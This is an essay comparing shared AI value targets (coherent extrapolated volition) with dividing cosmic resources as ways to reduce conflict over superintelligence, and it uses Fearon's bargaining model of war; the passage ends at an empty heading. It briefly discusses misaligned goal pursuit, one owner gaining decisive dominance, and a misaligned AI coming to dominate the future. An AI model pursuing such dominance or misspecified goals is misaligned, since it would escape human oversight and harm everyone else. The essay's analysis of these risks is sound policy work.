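# Sharing an AI's values or sharing resources: two ways to reduce conflict over superintelligence

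## Why groups might fight over superintelligence, and two ways to share it

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or organisation at nearly every task. Nobody has built one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, describing an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but do worse than one person in many fields, such as real-time conversation. The definition used here is stricter because it also requires outperforming organisations. This matters for questions of power because armies, governments and rival firms would be the ones resisting the owner of such a system.

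An AI's value target is the set of goals or values that its builders make it serve. Some writers call this the "alignment target", as in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI. The target could be one company's profits, one government's programme, one religion's idea of a good life, or something much broader.

Choosing goals for a superintelligence is a different problem from getting it to pursue them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose builders train it to make humans smile and which then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. If nobody can make a superintelligence pursue the goals they choose, it makes no difference who owns it, and fighting to own it is pointless. Any argument about sharing one therefore assumes that somebody will learn to control its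 goals.

Groups might fight over the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) because controlling it could look like winning everything. An AI that can do AI research could design a better successor, which could design a better one still, with each round faster than the last. This "intelligence explosion" might give the owner a decisive strategic advantage, a position of dominance that no rival can challenge. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, China would expect that if the United States alone had ASI, either the Communist Party would lose power altogether or China would stop being a great power. A group that set the AI's target values early might also be setting them for the whole future, in which Yudkowsky imagined stars and galaxies becoming our cities, with perhaps octillions of lives in them.

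According to IAPS, supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities, so reaching superintelligence a week early would not secure it, and China would probably keep its position if its systems stayed nearly as good as America's. But governments act on what they fear as well as on what happens. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of such systems or to deny them to rivals. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang have already proposed that great powers threaten to attack each other to enforce controls on AI, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is a reply to their proposal.

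### One AI for everyone, or a map of shares

If the danger is that one group will take everything, the obvious remedy is to promise that no group will. Groups can do that in two quite different ways.

Under a shared value target, the builders compute a single target from the values of everyone included, and the AI pursues it with all the resources. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would agree on wanting if it knew more and had thought longer. He guessed that the AI might model billions of people, find where their considered wishes agree, and set a few background rules for the whole world, leaving the details of people's lives alone. For example, ageing is a background rule we live under now, and he would like to reverse it. If nearly everyone would agree with him, people everywhere would stop growing frail. One of his stated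 aims was to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the AI's starting point.

A resource partition divides resources or territory so that each group can use its share according to its own values. If groups divided up the nearby stars, for example, a religious community could fill its region with places of worship, another group could fill its region with cities, and a third could leave its planets as it found them. The groups would not have to agree on how planets should be used, but they would have to agree on the borders and keep agreeing. For the partition to ease a race to build superintelligence, each group must also be able to count on having its region no matter who builds the AI first. Yudkowsky considered an extreme version, with a private universe for each person, and rejected it as a starting point.

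### Why rational sides fight at all

Either remedy is a kind of peace deal, so it helps to know why peace deals fail. The standard account is the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from a puzzle. War is costly and both sides know it, so they could have agreed beforehand to whatever outcome the war produces and saved the money and the lives. Each side's hope of gaining more than it lost doesn't explain why they failed to find a bargain that both preferred to war.

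Let the prize be worth 1. Side A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Then:

- A expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting.
- B expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting.

The two expectations add up to 0.8 because the fight destroys 0.2. A should accept any peaceful share above 0.5, and B should accept any share above 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for A. Both sides therefore do better than they would by fighting if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7, which is called the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the costs of fighting to A and B.

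Fearon needs few assumptions to show that this range exists. There must be some true probability that A would win, the prize must divide smoothly, and neither side may prefer a coin toss for all or nothing to a sure half. If both sides prefer the sure half, the range is wider and exists even when fighting is free. Slantchev (2014) works through the same model as a border on a line in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, and points out that the model places the new border somewhere inside the range but doesn't determine where.

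Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the stakes, so the same losses matter less when the stakes are higher. If the whole future is at stake, each side's losses from even a terrible war might equal only a hundredth of the future's value. The table shows the comparison with different numbers.

| Case | A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting |
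|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Same odds, far larger prize | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| A is certain to win | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| A is certain to win, at no cost | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | none; A takes everything |

Slantchev notes that a side that is sure to lose can still get something because it can harm the winner. In the last row, the losing side can't do this. Fearon rules this case out by assuming that both sides lose something by fighting, but a superintelligence that could disarm everyone else at once would come close to it. The losers would have to secure anything they are going to get before that point.

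The arithmetic applies to both remedies, but it is easier to see with a partition, where A's share is a single number. Under a shared value target, the AI follows one plan, and each group judges that plan by its own values. The plan must be worth more than 0.5 to A and more than 0.3 to B, or one of them would rather fight. A plan might be worth 0.9 to both groups if they want similar things, but only 0.4 to each if they want opposite things, in which case A would rather fight.

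### Three obstacles to a deal

Private information is the most familiar reason why sides fail to settle within the range. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each gains by exaggerating that strength. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B, based on what only it knows, puts its own at 0.7. If A won't accept less than 0.5 and B won't accept less than 0.6, no division of 1 satisfies both. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' estimate because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan.

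Whether bargaining can prevent a fight depends on what the sides are hiding. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), reports that if the sides know the balance of power and hide only how much they mind fighting, a mediator can always propose a peaceful split by dividing the prize in proportion to strength, here 0.6 to 0.4. If they hide their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. The strong must get more to keep them from fighting, which gives the weak a reason to pose as strong. An AI project's progress may well be easier to hide than an army, which would put superintelligence in this second case.

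When a prize can't be divided, there can be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, since a dispute over which prince should take it set off the Franco-Prussian war. He doubted that indivisibility explains many wars, because rulers can usually add money or land to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and treated indivisibility as a commitment problem, because a coin toss would divide the throne fairly enough if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Control of a single dominant AI seems similarly hard to divide, but the matter and energy under its control divide easily, and a partition relies on that. A shared value target leaves control undivided and tries to make the AI serve everybody.

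A commitment problem arises when all sides prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings often keep people honest, but they don't help here because whoever gets shot can't retaliate later. They would also fail if a superintelligence made its owner permanently dominant, since the other groups could not punish a broken promise.

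Fearon applies the same arithmetic to the gunslingers. Say A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if it strikes second. To keep A from striking, a deal must give it at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. To keep B from striking, the deal must give A at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. No deal meets both conditions, although both sides would be better off with an enforced 0.6 to 0.4 split. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often eliminate the range of acceptable deals. He argued that leaders did not reason that way even in July 1914, and thought such advantages were more likely to narrow the range and make other problems worse. Expected shifts in power cause a similar failure, because a side that will soon be much stronger can't easily promise not to use its strength.

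Fearon deliberately set aside some causes of war, such as leaders who misjudge out of pride or who don't suffer the war's harms themselves. Slantchev adds that peace can be expensive too, when each side must stay armed forever to keep what it has. The simple model also assumes two sides, each acting as a single decision-maker, but a race for superintelligence could involve several states and a handful of companies, and the companies may not always want what their governments want.

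### Three questions, and what evidence can answer them

The choice between the two remedies depends on three questions. Which is easier to commit to credibly, so that the losers of the race believe they will get what the winner promised? Which works better when groups disagree deeply about values? Which removes more of the reasons to fight? One remedy may not be better on all three, since a promise that everyone believes may still leave groups with much to fight over.

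Nobody has ever shared out a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophical argument can test whether a proposal makes sense and whether people with opposed values could each have reason to accept it, but not whether they would. Formal theory, such as Fearon's, can prove what follows from stated assumptions, but it can't supply the inputs. RAND, the American research institute, has built a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI roughly on a par with humans), in which each side weighs the advantage of moving first against the risks of hurrying. Policymakers can use it to compare strategies, but they still have to guess how large the advantage and the risks are. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage, Fearon and other contributors debate the more basic question of whether the greater danger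 lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before such systems exist.

Laboratory experiments and surveys record how real people divide a prize and whether they keep their word, but the sums are usually small and participants can't destroy one another. Partitions and civil-war settlements had higher stakes. People with armies did break promises, and historians can see which arrangements held. But the losing side generally survived to fight again. Mediators also didn't assign partitions at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of a border from the effect of the kind of war that led to it.

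International regimes for places like Antarctica and the deep seabed resemble the AI case in timing. Governments wrote the rules before anyone could profit much from the resources, which may also be why they agreed. Pledges by AI companies to share their gains involve the relevant people and technology, but no company has yet had to pay out on the scale superintelligence might require.

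## The case for one set of values that includes everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and still hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, so an AI that served Fred's volition would get him the diamond.

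### How the AI would work out what people want

The people in the AI's model would know more, think for longer, be closer to the people they wish they were, and have matured together. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become kinder. The AI would predict that a kinder Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it would leave the murder out of his volition.

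Yudkowsky classifies these predictions by their distance from the person as he is now. A prediction is short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, medium-distance if he would need a long education first, and long-distance if he couldn't understand it at all.

The AI would then act only where people's volitions agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machine and let people choose their own pizza. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

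If people's volitions agreed on nothing, the AI should fail visibly and safely instead of inventing an answer. Yudkowsky expected some agreement, because he thought many disagreements come from factual mistakes or from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. But he had no data on this. He relied on intuition even about whether most people want to be better than they are, and called his own intuition on that question "worthless reasoning".

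Yudkowsky intended CEV only as a starting point. It would first find out what system humanity wants, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He preferred this to starting with a separate system for each person, partly because humanity could later move from a collective system to individual ones but not back. While finishing the paper, he decided that his rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the starting design. If every change needed a broad compromise, people might never replace the programmers' first attempt, so he wanted a proposal that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the system. This would make mistakes easier to correct but give minorities less protection.

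### Advice for al-Qaeda programmers

Yudkowsky uses a character called Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world, to show how CEV could remove the motive to fight over the AI's starting point. Nobody else wants the programmers to listen to Dennis, but anyone who asks them for the world is making the same request. Yudkowsky therefore says he will delete people's own names from any advice they give him, and asks what general policy they would then recommend.

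He tests this on the hardest case his critics had raised, in which al-Qaeda programmers write the first superintelligence. He first answers that they would probably make a technical mistake and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as well-meaning academics might fill it with smiley faces. But suppose they are skilled enough to avoid that. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States, but they also fear ruining the future of Islam through an error they can't see.

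One of them proposes a thought experiment about what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, to stop him from ruining that future. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse. They need advice he could accept, and they would persuade him by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too.

Yudkowsky reasons that they would tell him to distrust his present self and build the AI around what he would want if he knew more and had thought longer. They can't persuade him to include only Muslims, so they would ask him to include the whole world. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone to accept Islam. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice. Both sides would therefore build much the same AI but expect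 it to reach opposite conclusions.

For this to work, the builders must fear their own errors. A programmer who is certain he is right has no use for advice meant to rescue people from mistakes. Yudkowsky accepts this and sets aside projects run by people like Dennis and projects without enough moral caution. He then asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He says he doesn't know, but thinks they could agree not to care as long as they didn't know. That may be right, but the projects he sets aside are the ones most likely to start a fight.

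The argument also depends on nobody knowing in advance what the AI will conclude. Take the earlier example, in which A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Suppose CEV will end in either A's ideal future, worth 1 to A and 0 to B, or B's ideal future, worth the reverse. If A is 80 percent sure that everyone would come round to its view, and B is 80 percent sure that everyone would come round to B's, then each values CEV at 0.8 and neither wants to fight. Here, estimates that can't both be right prevent a war, although in Fearon's account such estimates led Russia and Japan into one. If both thought the two endings equally likely, A would value CEV at 0.5, which is no more than it expects from fighting. If the outcome became known before the AI was running, the side whose future wasn't chosen would expect nothing from CEV and would rather fight.

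But builders who accept the deal because they fear mistakes will also want to check the answer before they switch the AI on for good, and what they see could lead them to back out. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks building a CEV system. If they look, they may be horrified that the future has no glorious deaths in battle and override it. If they don't look, a bug may turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky's compromise is a Last Judge, one tolerant person who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody else learns what the judge saw.

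### Agreeing on a method before the answer

The later Arbital version of the argument uses scientists instead of terrorists. Millikan believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is a million times lighter. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure or a figure in between. They could still agree to build an AI that weighs evidence properly and let it work out the mass.

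The comparison is imperfect because an electron has one mass, while people may not share one set of underlying values. Arbital grants this and makes a weaker claim. Alice and Bob may expect their volitions to differ, but until someone computes them, Alice can't tell Carol that justice requires the AI to follow Alice. Carol would agree only if she thought Alice's volition was closer to her own than Bob's. At that point, they might as well include everyone, which is the obvious place to stop. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out.

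Arbital uses the same reasoning to decide who counts as everyone. The AI would extrapolate the values of all living humans, but not those of animals or the dead. Animals and dead people can't withdraw their support or get angry at a project that leaves them out, and living people who care about them can speak for them. Young children and uncontacted tribes can't object either, but Arbital includes them because leaving out powerless people would be unkind and might offend their relatives, and because including them keeps the boundary simple.

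Basing an AI's values on everyone's could give animal-rights activists a reason to seize control of it, since most people don't share their priorities, but according to Arbital they wouldn't need to. Arbital uses a model from Bostrom in which each moral view has limited influence, most of which can go to the issues that matter most to that view. A small group that cares intensely about animals could use most of its influence on that issue and win, because most of humanity would have little to gain from hurting animals once superintelligence had made everyone rich.

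That helps a minority that cares a great deal when the majority barely cares, but not one whose opponents care just as much. The result also depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that must choose any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. Under that rule, a 51 percent majority that agreed about everything would always get its way. Thomas Cederborg points out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the bargaining in Bostrom's model starts from a random draw for dictator, which gives too much power to anyone who truly wants to hurt others.

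Arbital also says that CEV is too difficult for the first advanced AI. It proposes that the first should be a "task" AI that does a limited job to get humanity out of immediate danger, and that everyone could agree in advance to do CEV next. Until then, somebody would control the most powerful AI in the world and would only have promised to build the shared one. Arbital suggests setting up commitment mechanisms or checks and balances in advance so that the builders keep their word, but it doesn't describe any that would work. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, because the other parties may have no way to enforce the promise when it falls due.

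### Whether CEV discourages racing

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought CEV to a wider audience by devoting a section to it. Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, now treats it as a distraction. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to their 2025 book, he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that nobody can yet give an AI any particular goals, so whoever builds a superintelligence now would die with everyone else. They want leaders to decide whether to rush ahead, and only then discuss what superintelligence is for, because that discussion makes it look like a prize.

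If leaders do discuss it, MIRI advises them to avoid any proposal that encourages others to race or to break a future treaty. As an example of a proposal that does neither, it gives CEV for all living humans, which it calls "the obvious default coordination point". MIRI also says that people could argue endlessly over the principles and details, and it doesn't want those arguments to delay a ban.

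Yudkowsky said in 2004 that the programmers' choice of starting point would have a large effect on humanity, and that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final systems. He expected the choices to be too technical to fight over, since the code wouldn't mention Democrats or specify who rules Australia. That might keep the peace if nobody could predict whom each definition would favour. But a government with good AI advisers might be able to estimate this, and then the definition would be worth fighting over.

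CEV can discourage a race only if rivals believe the winner will build it. A government that expects its rival to promise CEV but install its own values has as much reason to race as before. The thought experiment shows why a cautious builder might choose CEV, but not how others could check that the builder had done so.

### If most people turn out to be selfish

Most people might not choose a decent future even after long reflection. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20 percent of humanity cares about fairness. The other 80 percent might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing. They might also vote to exclude the 20 percent altogether.

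He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a list of rights into the AI to prevent it. If he wrote down ten rights, he said, he would get at least three wrong, and al-Qaeda programmers could use the same excuse to write in their own. He would let programmers switch the system off before its final launch but never steer it. If CEV failed, he would allow them perhaps three tries at a different starting point, because with more they would be picking the answer they liked.

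Arbital considers a version in which 90 percent of people would happily own artificial people as slaves, and the AI's sponsors belong to the other 10 percent. The minority can reply that the usual reasons for sharing control no longer apply. Being fair to the 90 percent would be unfair to the slaves, and by assumption the 90 percent did nothing to support the project. If control were shared, the majority's enjoyment of being masters would outweigh the minority's feelings, however intense.

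Arbital's solution is to give the project's contributors a vote:

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth.
2. It then works out the CEV of the contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed, and uses this to vote yes or no on everyone's plan.
3. If the vote is no, the AI recomputes everyone's plan without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore other people if they had unchecked power.
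4. The contributors vote on the new plan in the same way. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down and the project thinks again.

The contributors can't amend either plan, and the AI counts only its prediction of what they would think on reflection, not their actual opinions. The AI must also ignore any tactical reason for voting no, such as a hope that the fallback would suit them better, and must stop everyone else from adjusting their wishes to please the contributors. These rules make the vote much less valuable than writing the plan.

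Even so, it brings back something to fight over. Suppose B, an outsider, values everyone's plan at 0.4 and expects 0.3 from fighting. If a no vote would leave B with nothing, B will accept the arrangement only if it thinks the chance of a no vote is below 25 percent. Above that, it would rather fight or try to become a contributor. The fallback plan might leave B with something, which would raise that limit. But the fallback plan would remove the desire to dominate others from people's volitions, and groups with that desire are among the most likely to fight.

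Weighting the vote by contribution also rewards anyone who builds more of the AI. If the project were open to every country, that could be useful, because a worried government could join instead of starting a rival. If it were one country's secret project, the weighting would reward winning the race. A shutdown also fails to discourage racing, since it leaves the people who built the AI free to try again.

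### What powerful people would give up

Readers of Arbital and of Bostrom's book have instead asked why the people most likely to build superintelligence would want to include everyone. In *Superintelligence 23*, part of an online reading group on the book, one participant presents the view that our rational goal is to include the smallest group that contains ourselves. This would be right for a group that was certain to take control without losing anything, like A in the last row of the earlier table. Such a group could still choose CEV out of conscience, but it wouldn't need to do so to avoid a fight.

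A commenter on the Arbital entry argues against giving everyone equal weight. If the aim is to stop people from fighting, the commenter says, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of "almost every researcher, investor, and regulator", and these are the people who could build superintelligence or stop others from building it.

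The commenter also doubts that equal weights for living people are the obvious compromise. A rich person could make a reasonable case for weights that match current influence, a traditionalist for including everyone who ever lived, and a parent of many children for giving votes to future generations.

The size of the problem depends on how far values differ. If A and B want nearly the same things, the plan might be worth 0.9 to each of them whatever their weights. But suppose they want opposite things, and A has 10 percent of the people and a 60 percent chance of winning a fight. If equal weights per person gave A a tenth of what it wanted, A would get 0.1, compared with the 0.5 it expects from fighting. Giving A 60 percent of the influence would satisfy both sides, much like the mediator's proposal to divide a prize in proportion to strength. But it would have the same weakness, because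 groups that can hide their true strength would exaggerate it to get more weight.

Equal weights avoid that dispute, since nobody gains by pretending to be powerful. They are also easy to state and hard to rig, which matters if people would otherwise argue over weights while racing to build superintelligence. The proposal therefore works best if powerful people care more about avoiding a fight than about losing influence. Someone replying to a comment under the entry pointed to new sections on selfish majorities and on who to include, but admitted that they probably wouldn't satisfy the commenter. The contributors' vote gives the builders back only the power to veto, and it gives investors and regulators no power unless they count as contributors.

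The commenter also expected the defence that superintelligence will make everyone so rich that nobody will care how much weight they get. The commenter accepted this for people who just want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and the commenter thought those wishes would almost always conflict because each uses up resources. Someone who wants the galaxy full of flourishing people and someone who wants it left untouched can't both have their way under a single plan for the whole galaxy, however rich they become.

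## The case for guaranteed shares under each group's own values

If there are two galaxies, the person who wants a galaxy full of people and the person who wants one left untouched can have one each. They only have to agree on who gets which galaxy and to stay out of each other's. They don't need to persuade each other, or to trust an AI's prediction of what they would both want after long reflection. A group can also check that it holds its territory more easily than it can check that an AI's plan reflects the group's considered wishes.

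### Many communities under one set of rules

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument of this kind, about societies on Earth, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for everyone. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls his alternative a sort of meta-utopia, a society in which people can try out many utopias, alone or together. Its framework was a minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people from force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts. According to Reason's review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick wanted to show that rational people with quite different utopias in mind would all choose this state as their common framework.

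The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar scheme by a different argument in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Liberal societies keep the peace by letting people do as they like unless they harm others. This works well while "harm" means violence and theft. But one person says that accepting gay marriage spreads disease, and another says that religious schools lead to hate crimes. If such indirect harms count, each group has a reason to ban the other's way of life, and the two sides can argue about the evidence indefinitely.

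In Alexander's fantasy, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservatives start colonies that ban sexual deviancy, admirers of Ayn Rand start colonies without business regulations, and dieters start one that bans open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Each colony writes a charter and chooses its own government, even an absolute monarchy. Nobody has to settle whether gay marriage is harmful, because people who disagree about it live on different islands.

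The wizard soon needs rules about more than borders. He bans war and stops colonies from emitting carbon that would damage the others. He lets each colony decide how much outside media to admit. He regulates how parents raise children, and he may tax people who use one colony's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper. A central government with an army enforces all this. The colonies therefore have to agree on many rules besides their borders, though they don't have to agree on what makes a good life.

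Alexander didn't think the scheme was practical, partly because Earth has no vast, unsettled frontier left. Space could provide that frontier.

### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, describes how groups with different values could divide the galaxies in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people have ordinary moral views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies that humanity can reach. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine.

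This works because the majority's values are satiable, meaning that a small amount of resources almost fully satisfies them. Good health, a home, friends and interesting work for everyone alive would use a tiny part of one galaxy. The utilitarians' values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them, but they lose very little by giving up one galaxy out of so many. The essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which humanity might control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before running into aliens. Even at the low end, one galaxy is 0.001 percent of the total.

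Satiable values also make a fight much easier to avoid. Suppose A is certain to win but would lose 1 percent of the prize by fighting. A does at least as well by giving B up to 1 percent as by fighting. If B's values are linear, 1 percent of the prize is worth only 1 percent as much to B as the whole, but if they are satiable, it may be worth 99 percent as much. A could make this offer without being generous, though nothing forces it to.

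The two kinds of values also call for different resources. "Mundane" values, such as raising children and enjoying weekends with friends, concern places near Earth and the near future. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, give distant galaxies and the far future as much weight as nearby places and the near future. *Stratified Utopia* describes a universe arranged in layers around Earth. The innermost layer is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out are people who live for centuries, then simulated worlds, then entirely non-human minds, and finally matter arranged to serve values we might not understand.

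In the author's example of the gain, each side values its preferred resources 100 times as much as the other kind. If they split everything in half, each gets 50.5 points out of a possible 101. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100. The author expects a market, a negotiation or even a war to push towards this division. So would a dictator who held both kinds of values, or an AI carrying out CEV, so sharing an AI's values and sharing resources could lead to the same division.

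The author still gives this outcome only about a 5 percent chance, found by multiplying rough probabilities for the four premises it depends on.

| Premise | What has to be true | Author's probability | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% | Humanity dies out first |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values have similar influence | 50% | One value system, or a misaligned AI, dominates |
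| Resource compatibility | The two still want different resources | 45% | People with mundane values start to want distant galaxies |
| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% | Nobody can enforce old agreements, or attack is easier than defence |

The estimate is for one layout, and the author says it could easily change. A partition doesn't strictly need the third premise, because groups could draw borders even if they all wanted the same kind of resource. But every partition needs the fourth premise, which the author doubts most.

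The author also thinks the layout is desirable, because nobody should have to mourn anything in the best future. Converting Earth to some exotic purpose would give many people something to mourn, while leaving it alone deprives the exotic side of almost nothing. But the author is uneasy about calling a division fair when one side gets 99 percent of the stars.

### When ordinary wants are satisfied

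People who are easy to satisfy now may become harder to satisfy as they get richer. Most people have several kinds of wants, and when money is short they spend first on the ones that matter most. As those are satisfied, each extra dollar goes to the wants that take the most money to satisfy. Forethought concludes that if people deliberately decide how to use the universe, most of it will go to their linear wants, or to the wants closest to linear.

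These wants may not be altruistic. Someone might want a thousand more blissful copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Forethought notes that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, while their wealth of about $16 trillion would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. This is weak evidence about people who own galaxies, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people generous. Forethought also expects that advice from superintelligent AI could lead more people to adopt linear values. Its rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear wants as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would be about one in a hundred of the people competing for galaxies.

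If two groups both have linear values, every galaxy that one group gets is a loss to the other. Forethought's example is Annie and Bob, who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods. Each could make a better trade with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than they could with each other. Annie and Bob might find a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores well on both sets of values, but Forethought thinks this is unlikely when each side's ideal is very specific. Dividing the resources would still spare them the losses of a war, so a bargaining range would exist. But an offer of 1 percent would not come close to satisfying the weaker side.

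Some mundane wants would probably stay small. A religious person who cares about Mecca or the Ganges can't replace it with a copy in another galaxy. *Stratified Utopia* uses the writer's own enjoyment of parties as an example, since that part of the writer doesn't care whether the universe is ten times larger. Even people who want status might compete for scarce land near Earth, because distant stars would be cheap. But the paper also predicts that some people will tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, and an AI with that instruction would want the distant galaxies even if its owner didn't.

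This gives groups a reason to divide the universe early. Forethought compares bargaining now with bargaining after everyone is rich. Many people would now happily give up distant galaxies in return for security and comfort, but once they had both, only the galaxies would be left to bargain over. But in an early deal, people would choose the terms when they know least about what they will want, and those whose wants later grew would have a reason to break it.

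### The one-way hatch

Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2004, when he asked why an AI shouldn't simply give every person their own wish. That would avoid what he called a tyranny of the majority. He answered that individual wishes might make a good final arrangement but a bad starting one, for the following reasons:

1. An arrangement based on individuals needs rules about who counts as an individual and what individuals may do to one another.
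2. If the AI starts from everyone's combined volition, that volition can rewrite the rules. It can even replace the whole system with one based on individuals.
3. If the AI starts from separate volitions, each one governs only its own part, so nobody has the authority to rewrite the rules between them.
4. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules exactly right, forever, on their first attempt.

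He called the move from a collective system to an individual one a "one-way hatch". He said he would have supported starting with individuals if the move had been possible only in the other direction.

Yudkowsky's main example is infants. A six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult human, since that expectation belongs to the parents. An AI that followed only the infant's own volition might turn it into something vastly more capable that never became human in the ordinary sense. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might not want what everyone else would call rescue. Under a collective system, everyone else's concern for these people would count. He thought a future civilisation might decide the infants should go their own way, but he didn't want the programmers to make that decision by accident.

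Yudkowsky also doubted that people would want to live completely separate lives. He had once favoured a rule against affecting anyone even slightly without their consent, but came to think it would eliminate much of human nature. When a reader objected that he only wanted control over his own life and wasn't imposing his libertarianism on anyone, Yudkowsky replied that choosing libertarianism for all of humanity would be imposing it. Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism was correct, his own design was wrong to allow coercion.

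But this way out is available only if the collective wants it. Yudkowsky accepted that he might turn out to be among the 5 percent of people who would have wanted a purely libertarian world, and that he would then have given up his one chance to get it. A system that can rewrite all its own rules is alarming to a group deciding whether to race, because it can also rewrite the rules that protect that group.

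His objection is strongest against a private universe for each person, run by an AI with no higher authority over it. Governments that held territory could renegotiate, as they do now. Groups that wanted a shared value target could also pool their shares and build one for themselves. But a group that benefits from a bad rule may refuse to change it, so a revisable partition needs a way to outvote that group.

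If every rule change needed unanimous consent, a single group could keep a mistake in place forever, but if a majority could change any rule, it could vote away a minority's share, so shares would not be guaranteed. A compromise would let a large majority change the rules on pollution, children and migration, but require a group's consent before taking any of its territory. Even then, the majority could ban what a minority wanted its territory for. Forethought lists such bans among the ways humanity could lose its most valuable futures.

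Groups could also leave most galaxies undivided until they knew more. That would let them correct mistakes, but they could still fight over most of the galaxies later. An allocation that expires has a similar drawback. *Stratified Utopia* considers giving everything to mundane values for a million years and then to exotic ones, but rejects this because people would eventually be told that their time was up.

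A revisable partition therefore only partly answers Yudkowsky, because making the deal easier to correct also weakens the guarantee. Forethought expects that superintelligence could enforce ironclad contracts. Such a contract would reassure a frightened government better than any treaty can today, but it would be hard to correct for the same reason.

### Objecting to what the neighbours do

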